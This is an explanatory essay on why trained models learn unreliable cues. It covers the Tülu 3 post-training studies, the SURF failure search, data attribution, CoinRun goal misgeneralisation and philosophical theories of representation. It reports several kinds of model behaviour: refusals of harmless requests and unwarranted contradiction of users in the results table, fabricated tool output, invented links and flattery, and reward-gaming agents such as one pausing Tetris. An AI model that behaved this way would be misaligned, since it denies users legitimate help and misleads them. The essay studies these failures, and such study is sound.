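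Geirhos and colleagues also argue that a network's success should not be attributed to a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains it. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish the walls of a maze by colour, until researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan gave similar advice in 1903, when he told his colleagues not to credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. If the rule is extended from abilities to goals, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that a system has a goal.

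### Chunky post-training

Murray and colleagues argue that language models learn unreliable cues through what they call chunky post-training. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Each chunk also has incidental patterns of phrasing and formatting, and the model can learn to associate the behaviour with those patterns. The problem is hard to spot by checking one dataset at a time, because formal language in coding prompts, for example, is a problem only if it is rare in the other datasets.

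Their main test case is Tülu 3, a model whose developers at the research institute Ai2 published all its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds with code to elaborately worded questions about other subjects. Of the 940,000 prompts in the data, 220 teach the model that Ai2 made it. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

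Some of these habits affect test scores. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers use SymPy, a software library for algebra. In the other mathematics sets, 0.07% of the prompts contain LaTeX. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so it makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. They also put 1,500 logic questions into the format of a dataset that asks for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2, a model from another developer, barely changed.

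Independent work supports the role of phrasing. Shaib (2025) reports in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models learn to associate particular sentence structures with particular subject areas, and that this association can override a prompt's meaning.

Murray and colleagues distinguish these failures from classical shortcuts, where the right feature is usually well defined, like the shape of a star. Post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show where it should stop. For instance, one of Tülu 3's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. Around 250 are questions about when someone invented something he didn't invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and every answer correctly points out the mistake. But the trained model also generated the false claim that Benjamin Franklin didn't invent the lightning rod.

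The distinction seems to be one of degree, because the pictures of stars and moons also left it unclear whether shape or location mattered. But in that case the designers could say exactly what they wanted and move the stars around, whereas nobody can list every occasion when an assistant should contradict its user.

### How SURF searches for failures

Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF to find such behaviour before users do. It takes a rubric, which describes the failure to look for, and a set of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". They extracted the attributes from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data.

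In each round the program draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts this way. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric, where anything above 70 is an unambiguous failure. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

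$$w(a) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind it. An attribute behind two prompts that scored 90 and 80 gets a weight of 170. In the next round the program draws it almost three times as often as one behind a single prompt that scored 60. Scores usually level off within 5 to 15 rounds. Because each run settles on its own kind of prompt, Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 in parallel.

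They then took 75 outputs of the search for each model and behaviour and counted how many violated the rubric. These are some of the results:

| Model | Needless code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unwarranted contradiction | Refusal of a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
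| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

SURF looks for failures and keeps the worst, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that the search could fill its list with unwarranted refusals, not that the model refuses everything. The commercial models date from late 2025, and the figures are weak evidence about their successors. Comparisons between models also need care because the attributes came from Tülu 3's own data, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

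The failures depended little on the exact wording of the prompts. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. When they gave the Claude models Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

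In the arithmetic example, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied most correct sums of small numbers, not only 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in many ways, 20 times each. It said no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". They found no clear pattern in which wordings led to a denial. The model's answer depends on the wording and not on the sum, as the data view predicts, but nobody has shown which cue is responsible or which training examples taught the model to respond to it that way.

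### Tracing a failure to the data

For Tülu 3, they could also trace bad answers back to the training data with a companion program called TURF. A language model first lists ten attributes for every prompt and every answer in the training data, and TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. When the model gives a bad answer, one judge describes the answer without seeing the rubric, and another picks out the attributes most responsible for the violation. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and counts which clusters their prompts fall into. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt that belongs to the cluster with the highest count. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 answer attributes had prompts in the cluster for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary".

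That number suggests a cause but doesn't prove one, because TURF doesn't adjust for how common an attribute is in the data as a whole. A very common attribute could score highly without causing anything. The better evidence comes from changing the data and training again.

Murray and colleagues did this with the inventions by training models on different numbers of examples that reject a false claim and examples that accept a true one. Removing rejections or adding acceptances made the models less likely to deny true claims, and in every case they still rejected over 90% of false ones. Leaving out the rest of the dataset that teaches pushing back also made them less likely to deny true claims, so examples that didn't mention inventions had contributed to the error.

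They ran a similar experiment on a harmless quirk. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanies 93% of such problems in its training data. Models trained without the phrase never used it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports a more serious case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. After a round of post-training, a model called OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests. Removing the examples that a probe had flagged and then retraining significantly reduced this behavior.

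This evidence shows that particular training examples cause particular habits, at least in open models, but it leaves out much of how companies train their products. Murray and colleagues traced failures only to the example answers that a model learns to copy, and their retraining experiments did not include a full course of reinforcement learning. When they followed several habits through Tülu 3's later training, some grew stronger and others weaker, and they could not predict which. Making the model larger did not remove the habits, which were present in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

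### Predicting habits before training

Predicting from the data what a model will learn is more convincing than explaining a failure afterwards, because an explanation that starts from the failure may find a plausible cue every time. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made such predictions in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using preference data, which pair a preferred answer to a prompt with a rejected one. Before training, they ran the pairs through a model and used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into features people can often interpret, to find what distinguished the preferred answers. They then trained the model and measured what had changed. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed overall, and 58% when they tied the changes to particular kinds of prompt.

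Some of the habits they found appear only in narrow circumstances. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a companion piece to the paper, describes a model that began to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although a general test for flattery showed almost no change. The model also offered more web links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. As with conditional misalignment, a test that doesn't include the right cue can miss such habits.

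This is the best evidence for the data view, because it predicts behaviour without reference to goals. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset they used for training. Their result shows that one can identify a habit from the data, but it doesn't show that one can predict how far the habit will spread in unfamiliar situations.

A case from OpenAI suggests that the spread is the harder part to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' mentions of goblins and gremlins to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The reward meant to encourage that personality tended to favour answers that contained such words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, yet during training the words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion.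 If the model had learned exactly the correlation in its rewards, the words would have become more common only with the prompt. OpenAI adds that developers may reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which would put the habit into the data without its original cue. But the correlation alone doesn't explain why the habit first spread beyond the prompt.

### When a cue looks like a goal

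The agent in CoinRun keeps heading for the wrong place through a whole level, whereas a language model that wrongly says "no" does so in a single sentence. A list of cues doesn't seem to explain how so many of the agent's different moves serve one goal. The evidence from language models can't settle this, because Murray and colleagues looked only at single replies.

A defender of the data view can answer that the agent learns its skill and its direction separately. Training on thousands of levels gives it a policy that can get past almost any obstacle, and a cue only has to supply the direction. The same cue appears on the screen after each move, so the agent keeps responding to it, which looks like determination from outside. This fits the agent that went through the wall and kept going right. That agent would still have a behavioural objective as Langosco and colleagues define the term,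 so in such cases the two views can agree on every move the agent makes. A developer can use the cue to decide which levels to add to the training set, and the goal to guess more quickly what the agent will do next.

The explanation from unreliable cues works less well when behaviour depends on results. Geirhos and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a program learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. But pausing works every time, so it isn't an unreliable cue, and it is easiest to understand by asking what it achieves. Morgan's rule favours the simpler explanation only if that explanation is adequate.

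The views lead to different predictions about what a system will do when something removes the cue or blocks the usual route. A system that only responds to cues should stop, wander or turn to some other cue, unless its training covered that situation. A system that represents a goal and can plan should look for another way to reach that goal.

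## The view that features and goals depend on the environment a system is in

On another view, what a system detects or aims at depends partly on its environment, whereas both of these predictions treat a cue or a goal as something the system takes with it. A mechanism responds to physical differences, such as the weight of a disc or a dark patch on the retina. Whether its response counts as detecting a coin or a fly also depends on what usually causes those differences in the mechanism's environment and on what purpose the response serves there. The same applies to aims, so moving a system could change what it detects or aims at even if the system itself stays the same.

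*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* applies a version of this idea to neural networks, but the idea is much older. Its best-known examples are a vending machine, a tick, a frog and a bacterium.

### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States, with a device inside that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. He calls the device a two-bitser, after old slang for 25 cents. An acceptable coin puts it into a physical state he labels Q. The device sometimes makes mistakes, such as going into Q when someone inserts a slug (a worthless disc of the right size and weight) or rejecting a genuine quarter.

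Suppose the owner ships the device to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine accepts both. The device works in Panama without adjustment, and the same discs put it into the same physical state as before. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but in Panama the device counts as detecting quarter-balboas, and its mistake is accepting a US quarter.

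Dennett concludes that the device is a detector of quarters because of the purpose of the people who build, own and use it, not because of anything inside it. They can change that purpose without changing the device. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, it correctly detects one the first time it accepts one there. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states acquire a new meaning only once someone sees that it is useful and uses it.

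He then applies the same reasoning to living things, with natural selection in place of the franchise holder. Where the evidence supports more than one account of what an organ is for, he thinks no further fact decides between them. Many philosophers accept his account of the machine but reject this extension, because they believe a person's thoughts have a definite meaning regardless of how anyone interprets them.

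The surroundings also determine how often the device is wrong. Suppose it accepts every quarter and every slug of a certain kind. If one disc in 1,000 is such a slug, 99.9% of its acceptances are correct. If half the discs are, that falls to 50%. Dennett points out that engineers sensibly tolerate a crude detector while slugs are rare, because a better one would cost more than it saved. Training can have a similar result, as in the maze games where agents kept pursuing a proxy that failed in only a few percent of levels.

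### What an animal can sense and do

Uexküll used the tick to explain his idea of an Umwelt. In his account, a tick waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way through the hair to a bare patch and bores in. The tick needs only smell, touch and warmth to hunt, so its Umwelt contains no colours or shapes, and in a sense no mammals. Uexküll reported that a tick will bore through an artificial membrane and drink whatever liquid is behind it if the temperature is right.

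Real ticks also use a few other cues, such as carbon dioxide, but the example still works. In a wood, something warm that smells of butyric acid is almost certainly a mammal, so a tick that responds to those cues finds blood. In a laboratory, the same responses lead it to a warm membrane. The description "mammal detector" is therefore accurate only for a tick in the wood.

The American psychologist James Gibson described the relation between an animal and its environment in terms of affordances, which are the actions an environment makes possible for a particular animal. The surface of a pond affords walking to a water strider but not to a horse, and a ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. Affordances exist whether or not the animal perceives them correctly, so a bird that flies into a window has misjudged what the glass affords. Gibson also believed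 that animals perceive affordances directly, without inference. That claim is controversial, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

Affordances help explain why the CoinRun agent's goal was so hard to name, because its apparent goal depended partly on whether it could pass through the wall. While the wall was solid, moving right always ended beside it, so the agent seemed to be running to the wall. When researchers made the wall permeable, the same policy took the agent past it.

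Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made a similar point in 1969. He argued that the complexity of an ant's behaviour largely reflects the complexity of its surroundings, and that the same is true of people. In *Environments of Intelligence*, Greif distinguishes two readings of this claim. Simon's critic Joseph Weizenbaum thought it belittled people by treating them as simple mechanisms. Greif finds it more plausible that Simon was crediting the environment with part of what people achieve. On either reading, an observer may infer a plan from an ant's winding path when the path only reflects the shape of the ground.

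### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model, which lets researchers measure the relation. In the model, a person uses imperfect cues, such as today's temperature and rainfall, to judge something they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. One side of the lens represents the environment and the other represents the person (Brunswik Society, 2025). Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond brought the model's equation into the study of judgement, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018).

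Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the mathematics. Let $X_1, \dots, X_k$ be the cues, $Y_e$ the true value and $Y_s$ the person's judgement of it. One linear model predicts the truth from the cues, and another predicts the judgement from the same cues:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s.$$

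The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ describe how the truth depends on each cue, and the weights $\beta_{s,j}$ describe how the judge uses it. The terms $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are whatever the models fail to predict. The lens model equation is then

$$r = G \, R_e \, R_s + C \sqrt{1 - R_e^2} \, \sqrt{1 - R_s^2},$$

where every term is a correlation:

- $r$, the judge's achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
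- $R_e$, the predictability of the environment, is the correlation between the truth and what the environment's model predicts.
- $R_s$, the judge's consistency, is the correlation between the judgements and what the judge's model predicts.
- $G$, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two models.
- $C$ is the correlation between $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$. It can differ from zero if, for instance, the judge makes good use of a cue that the researchers left out.

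Suppose that $R_e = 0.9$, $R_s = 0.95$ and $C = 0$. If $G = 0.95$, achievement ($r$) is $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 0.81. If $G$ is only 0.1, $r$ falls to about 0.09 and the judgements are almost worthless, even though the environment is just as predictable and the judge just as consistent. Making the judge perfectly consistent ($R_s = 1$) would still leave $r$ at only 0.09.

$G$ can fall this far without any change in the judge. If there are two cues, and the truth depends only on the first while the judge uses only the second, then the environment's model predicts a multiple of the first cue and the judge's model predicts a multiple of the second. If both weights are positive, $G$ is the correlation between the cues. If that correlation is 0.95 in training and 0.1 in deployment, achievement falls from 0.81 to 0.09, although the judge's and the environment's weights stay the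 same. This is a covariate shift; in a concept shift the environment's weights change too, and $G$ can become negative. At $G = -0.95$, achievement would be −0.81, a reversal like the one in the coloured digits.

A typical neural network classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so an $R_s$ below 1 means that a linear model of the chosen cues misses part of what the classifier does, not that the classifier is inconsistent. $R_s$ is a correlation, so it can also fall in a new environment just because the cues vary less there.

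Karelaia and Hogarth combined 78 papers on human judgement, which covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. Neither matching nor consistency had much correlation with predictability (−0.01 and 0.08), so people used the cues about as well, and about as consistently, in unpredictable environments as in predictable ones. One can therefore measure the judge's contribution to success separately from the environment's. But matching ($G$) depends on both, because it compares the judge's use of the cues with their value in a particular environment.

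### What a frog's eye detects

Applying the lens model requires first deciding what the judge is judging. The answer is obvious for a weather forecaster, but philosophers have argued for decades about what a frog is judging.

The argument starts from an experiment in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). The researchers recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects around inside a metal hemisphere in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded strongly when a small dark object entered their part of the visual field and moved about in it. These fibres did not respond to changes in the overall lighting, the straight edge of a large object, or a colour photograph of grass and flowers waved in front of the eye. They responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not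 when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but a frog will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, and will starve among food that isn't moving. So the fibres might detect flies, food, or small dark moving things.

What counts as a mistake depends on which of these descriptions is right. When the frog swallows a lead pellet, the fibres' response is an error if they detect flies or food, but not if they detect small dark moving things. When it eats a beetle, their response is an error only if they detect flies.

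If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. On this view, her thought meant "a cat or a small fox", so she hasn't made a mistake. By the same reasoning, no network could misgeneralise. An agent that passes the line and goes for the yellow gem would have been looking for "lines or gems" all along.

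### Bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, looked for the simplest mistake in nature and found it in marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north also points downwards, so a bacterium that swims that way reaches sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacterium up into water with more oxygen, which kills it.

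One can also move the bacterium instead of using a magnet. In the southern hemisphere, magnetic south generally leads down, and the local bacteria swim that way. Kirschvink found south-seeking bacteria at four of the five places he sampled in Australia, whereas those in a Hawaiian stream sought north. A northern bacterium released in Australia would swim north, which would take it up into water that is toxic to it. Its magnets would still work perfectly, as an animal's senses may in the ecological traps that biologists describe.

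Whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on what its magnets indicate, even though the physical facts are the same on each reading. If they indicate water without oxygen, they are wrong both near the bar magnet and in Australia. If they indicate the earth's magnetic north, they are wrong near the bar magnet but right in Australia, where the bacterium dies anyway. If they indicate only the direction of the field where they are, they are right in both cases.

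Biologists may also be wrong about what the magnets are for. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* describes a species in the northern hemisphere that swims away from the pole expected to attract it, which casts doubt on the accepted account of magnetic navigation. Doubts of this kind also apply to any theory that derives what a state represents from its function.

### Answers from history

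Still, the most popular answer is to derive it from function. The theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys usually define a mechanism's function as whatever led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve the mechanism. This makes room for error, because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. But two leading versions of this approach disagree about the frog.

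Ruth Millikan bases the signal's meaning on how the frog uses it. The mechanism that shoots out the tongue survived because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it could do only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means that food is present, and it is wrong when a lead pellet triggers it. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) generalises this approach. If a system responds to a state $R$ with behaviour $B$, and its purpose is to achieve an end $E$, then $R$ represents the condition $C$ in which $B$ will bring about $E$.

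His example is the vervet monkey, which looks up when it hears the alarm call for eagles. Looking up is useful only when there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle". It would mean this even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, since looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal. A detector can therefore be wrong most of the time without losing its function.

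Karen Neander considers what causes the signal. A frog's eye has never been able to detect nutritional value, so selection can't have preserved it for responding to nutrition. Selection preserved a tendency to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, so a frog that responds to a small, dark, moving pellet has detected it correctly. The theory still allows for errors, such as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

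The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates the difference with an imaginary animal, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. The brain state represents a place without snorf on Millikan's theory, but red on Neander's.

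This is almost exactly a case of goal misgeneralisation, with natural selection in place of the reward. Pietroski's test for the kimu resembles moving the coin. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk over to it. Neander's description would lead us to expect this, but Millikan's would not. Millikan's description does explain why there are kimu with this brain state, and why walking to the flag is a disaster. Her defenders, such as Carolyn Price, add that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But for predicting what a system will do in a new environment, what triggers its responses matters more than why those responses were useful.

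Dretske suggested another way of using history, which applies when a creature can learn any number of new signs of the same distant thing. No fixed list of signs then matches what the creature's internal state is for, so the best candidate is the thing itself. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a moment when learning stops and mistakes begin, and that nothing marks such a moment in an animal's life. A network does have such a moment if its developers freeze its weights before release. But this doesn't settle what the CoinRun agent learned, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

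### Answers from present use, and the view that no fact decides

Donald Davidson imagined that particles might collide in a swamp and by chance form an exact copy of him. Nobody could tell this Swampman from Davidson, but historical theories imply that its brain states would have no functions and represent nothing, because it has no history of selection or learning.

A more realistic version of the problem arises with trained systems. Suppose one developer rewards an agent for touching the coin, and another rewards a second agent for reaching the spot where the coin is, which is always at the end of the level. Both reward programs give the same rewards at the same times. If everything else is equal, including the random seed, the two training runs perform the same calculations and produce identical weights. A historical theory could still assign the agents different goals because they were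 rewarded for different things, even though they would behave identically in every new level.

One alternative is to define a mechanism's function by what it is good for now. The philosopher Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever happened in the past. In Australia the northern bacterium's magnets do only harm, so a theory based on their actual contribution would give them no function to fail at. Nanay can still say that the magnets have the function of indicating water without oxygen, because doing so would help the bacterium, and that they fail at it. His account of function has attracted heavy criticism. Defining an artefact's function by its present use creates another difficulty, because an owner could turn failures into successes by announcing a new purpose.

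Dennett thinks the frog's signal has no single correct interpretation. The philosopher Karl Bergman defends a milder version of this view, in which the uncertainty about frogs resembles ordinary vagueness and needn't extend to human beliefs. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is less willing to leave such questions open. He notes that psychologists may agree about what an organism responds to and how it behaves but disagree about what it represents, as they do about whether certain brain cells represent other people's goals or only their movements. Shea regards this as a gap in the foundations of the field, and his theory lets functions come from natural selection, learning with feedback or a contribution to survival.

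For a network with fixed weights, accepting Dennett's answer seems to cause few problems. Developers can find out which inputs trigger a state and what the state causes without settling what it really represents. But when they call something an error, they need to say which function they have in mind.

### One network, three kinds of error

The pneumonia network shows why. Suppose that one of its internal states becomes active whenever an X-ray shows the kind of metal token that technicians use at Mount Sinai, and that this state raises the network's estimate of pneumonia. The designers intended it to detect pneumonia, but its training history, understood in Neander's way, made it a detector of tokens. If an archivist then starts using the state to find the Mount Sinai X-rays in an unlabelled pile, in present use it detects whether an X-ray came from that hospital.

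Consider three X-rays that all activate the state:

| X-ray | By the designers' intention (pneumonia) | By training history (token) | By present use (Mount Sinai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient at Mount Sinai, with a token | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Pneumonia patient at another hospital that uses the same tokens | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Pneumonia patient at Mount Sinai, with a button that looks like a token | Correct | Error | Correct |

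Each description makes a different X-ray the mistake, although the state is active in all three and the network is working normally. (Some of the correct answers are lucky. The button has nothing to do with pneumonia.)

Training history may not give a single answer either. On Millikan's approach, training kept the state because it helped the network match the correct labels, so its function would be to indicate pneumonia after all. When the feedback in training is correct, as it is by definition in goal misgeneralisation, this approach will usually assign the function the designers intended. It assigns a different one when the reward itself is wrong. Judged by its training history, the boat-racing agent succeeded when it circled through the targets, even though this was not what its designers intended.

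Goals change with use in the same way. Langosco and colleagues counted the CoinRun agent as a failure because it ran past the coin. If a games company used the same agent to check that every level can be completed, running past the coin would be what the company wanted, and stopping to collect it would waste time.

### Whether the view predicts anything

A sceptic can say that all this is only redescription. The two-bitser accepts the same discs in Panama whatever anyone calls them. The network's output follows from its weights and the X-ray, so changing its label from "pneumonia detector" to "token detector" doesn't change its answers.

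The sceptic is right that if someone already knows the weights and the exact input, a theory of what the states represent will not improve their prediction of an individual output. But people who study animals or networks rarely know that much, and they want explanations that cover more than one response. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that it helps to treat even simple detectors as representing something. One of his examples is a nerve cell in crickets that fires in response to the ultrasound of hunting bats and makes the cricket steer away.

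Artiga borrows from Dretske a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. The sound of a bat is the triggering cause when the cell fires on a particular night. The structuring cause is that the cell's firing went along with bats in the past, which is why the cell is connected to the cricket's steering. A description of the wiring alone would leave that out. In the X-ray network, the token on a particular patient would be the triggering cause of a false alarm, and the structuring cause would be the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospital systems. A developer who knows only the triggering cause might cover up the tokens, but the structuring cause gives reason to expect that the network would then use other signs of the hospital, of which there were plenty.

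Dretske thought that only learned states could explain behaviour in this way, which would exclude the cricket's inborn cell. Artiga disagrees, but a trained network's states are learned, so they could explain its behaviour on either view.

The view also has a practical use, because it gives evaluators a reason to describe a system and its environment together. "This network detects pneumonia" is incomplete, just as "this ledge is the right height for sitting" is. A fuller description would add that the test mixed X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of disease. One could then predict that the network will do worse on X-rays from a single source, as it did in Indiana, because their origin doesn't help it predict disease.

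The lens model can make such predictions numerical. In the case where the judge and the truth depend on different cues, an evaluator could measure the correlation between those cues on unlabelled inputs from the new environment. If the correlation had dropped from 0.95 to 0.1, the evaluator could forecast, without checking any answers, that achievement would fall from 0.81 to 0.09. The sceptic can't call this a mere change of label, because the forecast could turn out to be false.

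Such a forecast assumes that the cues still relate to the correct answers in the same way, which unlabelled inputs can't confirm. It also requires a list of the cues the network uses, and nobody can draw up a complete one for a large model. The forecast is useful only if those cues vary from place to place. If a network had learned to recognise diseased lung tissue itself, in any hospital and on any machine, a forecast wouldn't need to describe its surroundings.

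## Whether capable systems learn features that hold in every environment

Some researchers expect capable networks to learn more and more features that hold in every environment. Their main evidence is that networks with different designs and training data come to represent the same inputs in similar ways. If so, the shared features probably reflect the world rather than quirks of one training set, and they might keep working when the environment changes.

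The best-known version of this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave. A photograph and its caption are two projections of the same events, so a system that models either kind of data well enough must also model those events. Critics reply that the networks are alike because people built them for similar purposes and trained them on similar data.

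### How to measure whether two networks are alike

Researchers compare two networks by showing them the same inputs and checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the twelfth unit of one need not correspond to the twelfth unit of the other.

Huh and colleagues mostly count shared neighbours. For each input $i$, they find the $k$ inputs whose activations are most similar in network $a$, do the same in network $b$, and compute the overlap:

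$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}.$$

The average over all inputs is 1 if the networks agree on every neighbour. Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs at once. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the two networks' activations for one input, after subtracting the averages, then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

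where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. The researchers then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images. They scored the match by the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour with the 1,024 pairs they used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16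 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. It adds that the narrower set of solutions should generalise better. But the tendency towards simplicity is also one reason networks adopt shortcuts, so the argument has to rely on varied tasks to rule those shortcuts out. The paper accepts that a system built for a single purpose may do well with representations "detached from reality".

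They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. The best possible representation $f$ for this task satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

so two observations are similar to the extent that one makes the other more likely nearby. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, the right-hand side is the same for both, up to the constant $c$, and a vision model and a language model end up with the same arrangement. Colours come close to this in practice. Huh and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of colours in pictures and of colour words in text both give roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

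Real images and texts don't match one to one, and Huh and colleagues note that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". A more serious limit for deployment is that the probabilities in the formula come from the training data. If cows nearly always appear near grass there, every perfect learner with similar data will place cows near grass. These learners would agree with each other, but they could all be wrong about the cow on the beach.

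### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a related conjecture in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He proposes that most physical systems have short summaries that contain everything relevant to distant parts of the world. A gear, for example, contains a vast number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all that anyone needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. He also conjectures that such summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many kinds of mind will learn them.

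Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about the last of these claims. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explains them with a different hidden variable, $\Lambda_A$ or $\Lambda_B$. Each variable must account for everything that the observations have in common, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one observation from the other:

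$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Alice's variable is a natural latent if either observation alone also determines it. Temperature is an example, because it accounts for what two distant samples of a gas in equilibrium have in common, and a thermometer in either sample can measure it. The theorem states that Bob's variable then determines Alice's, whatever variable Bob chose.

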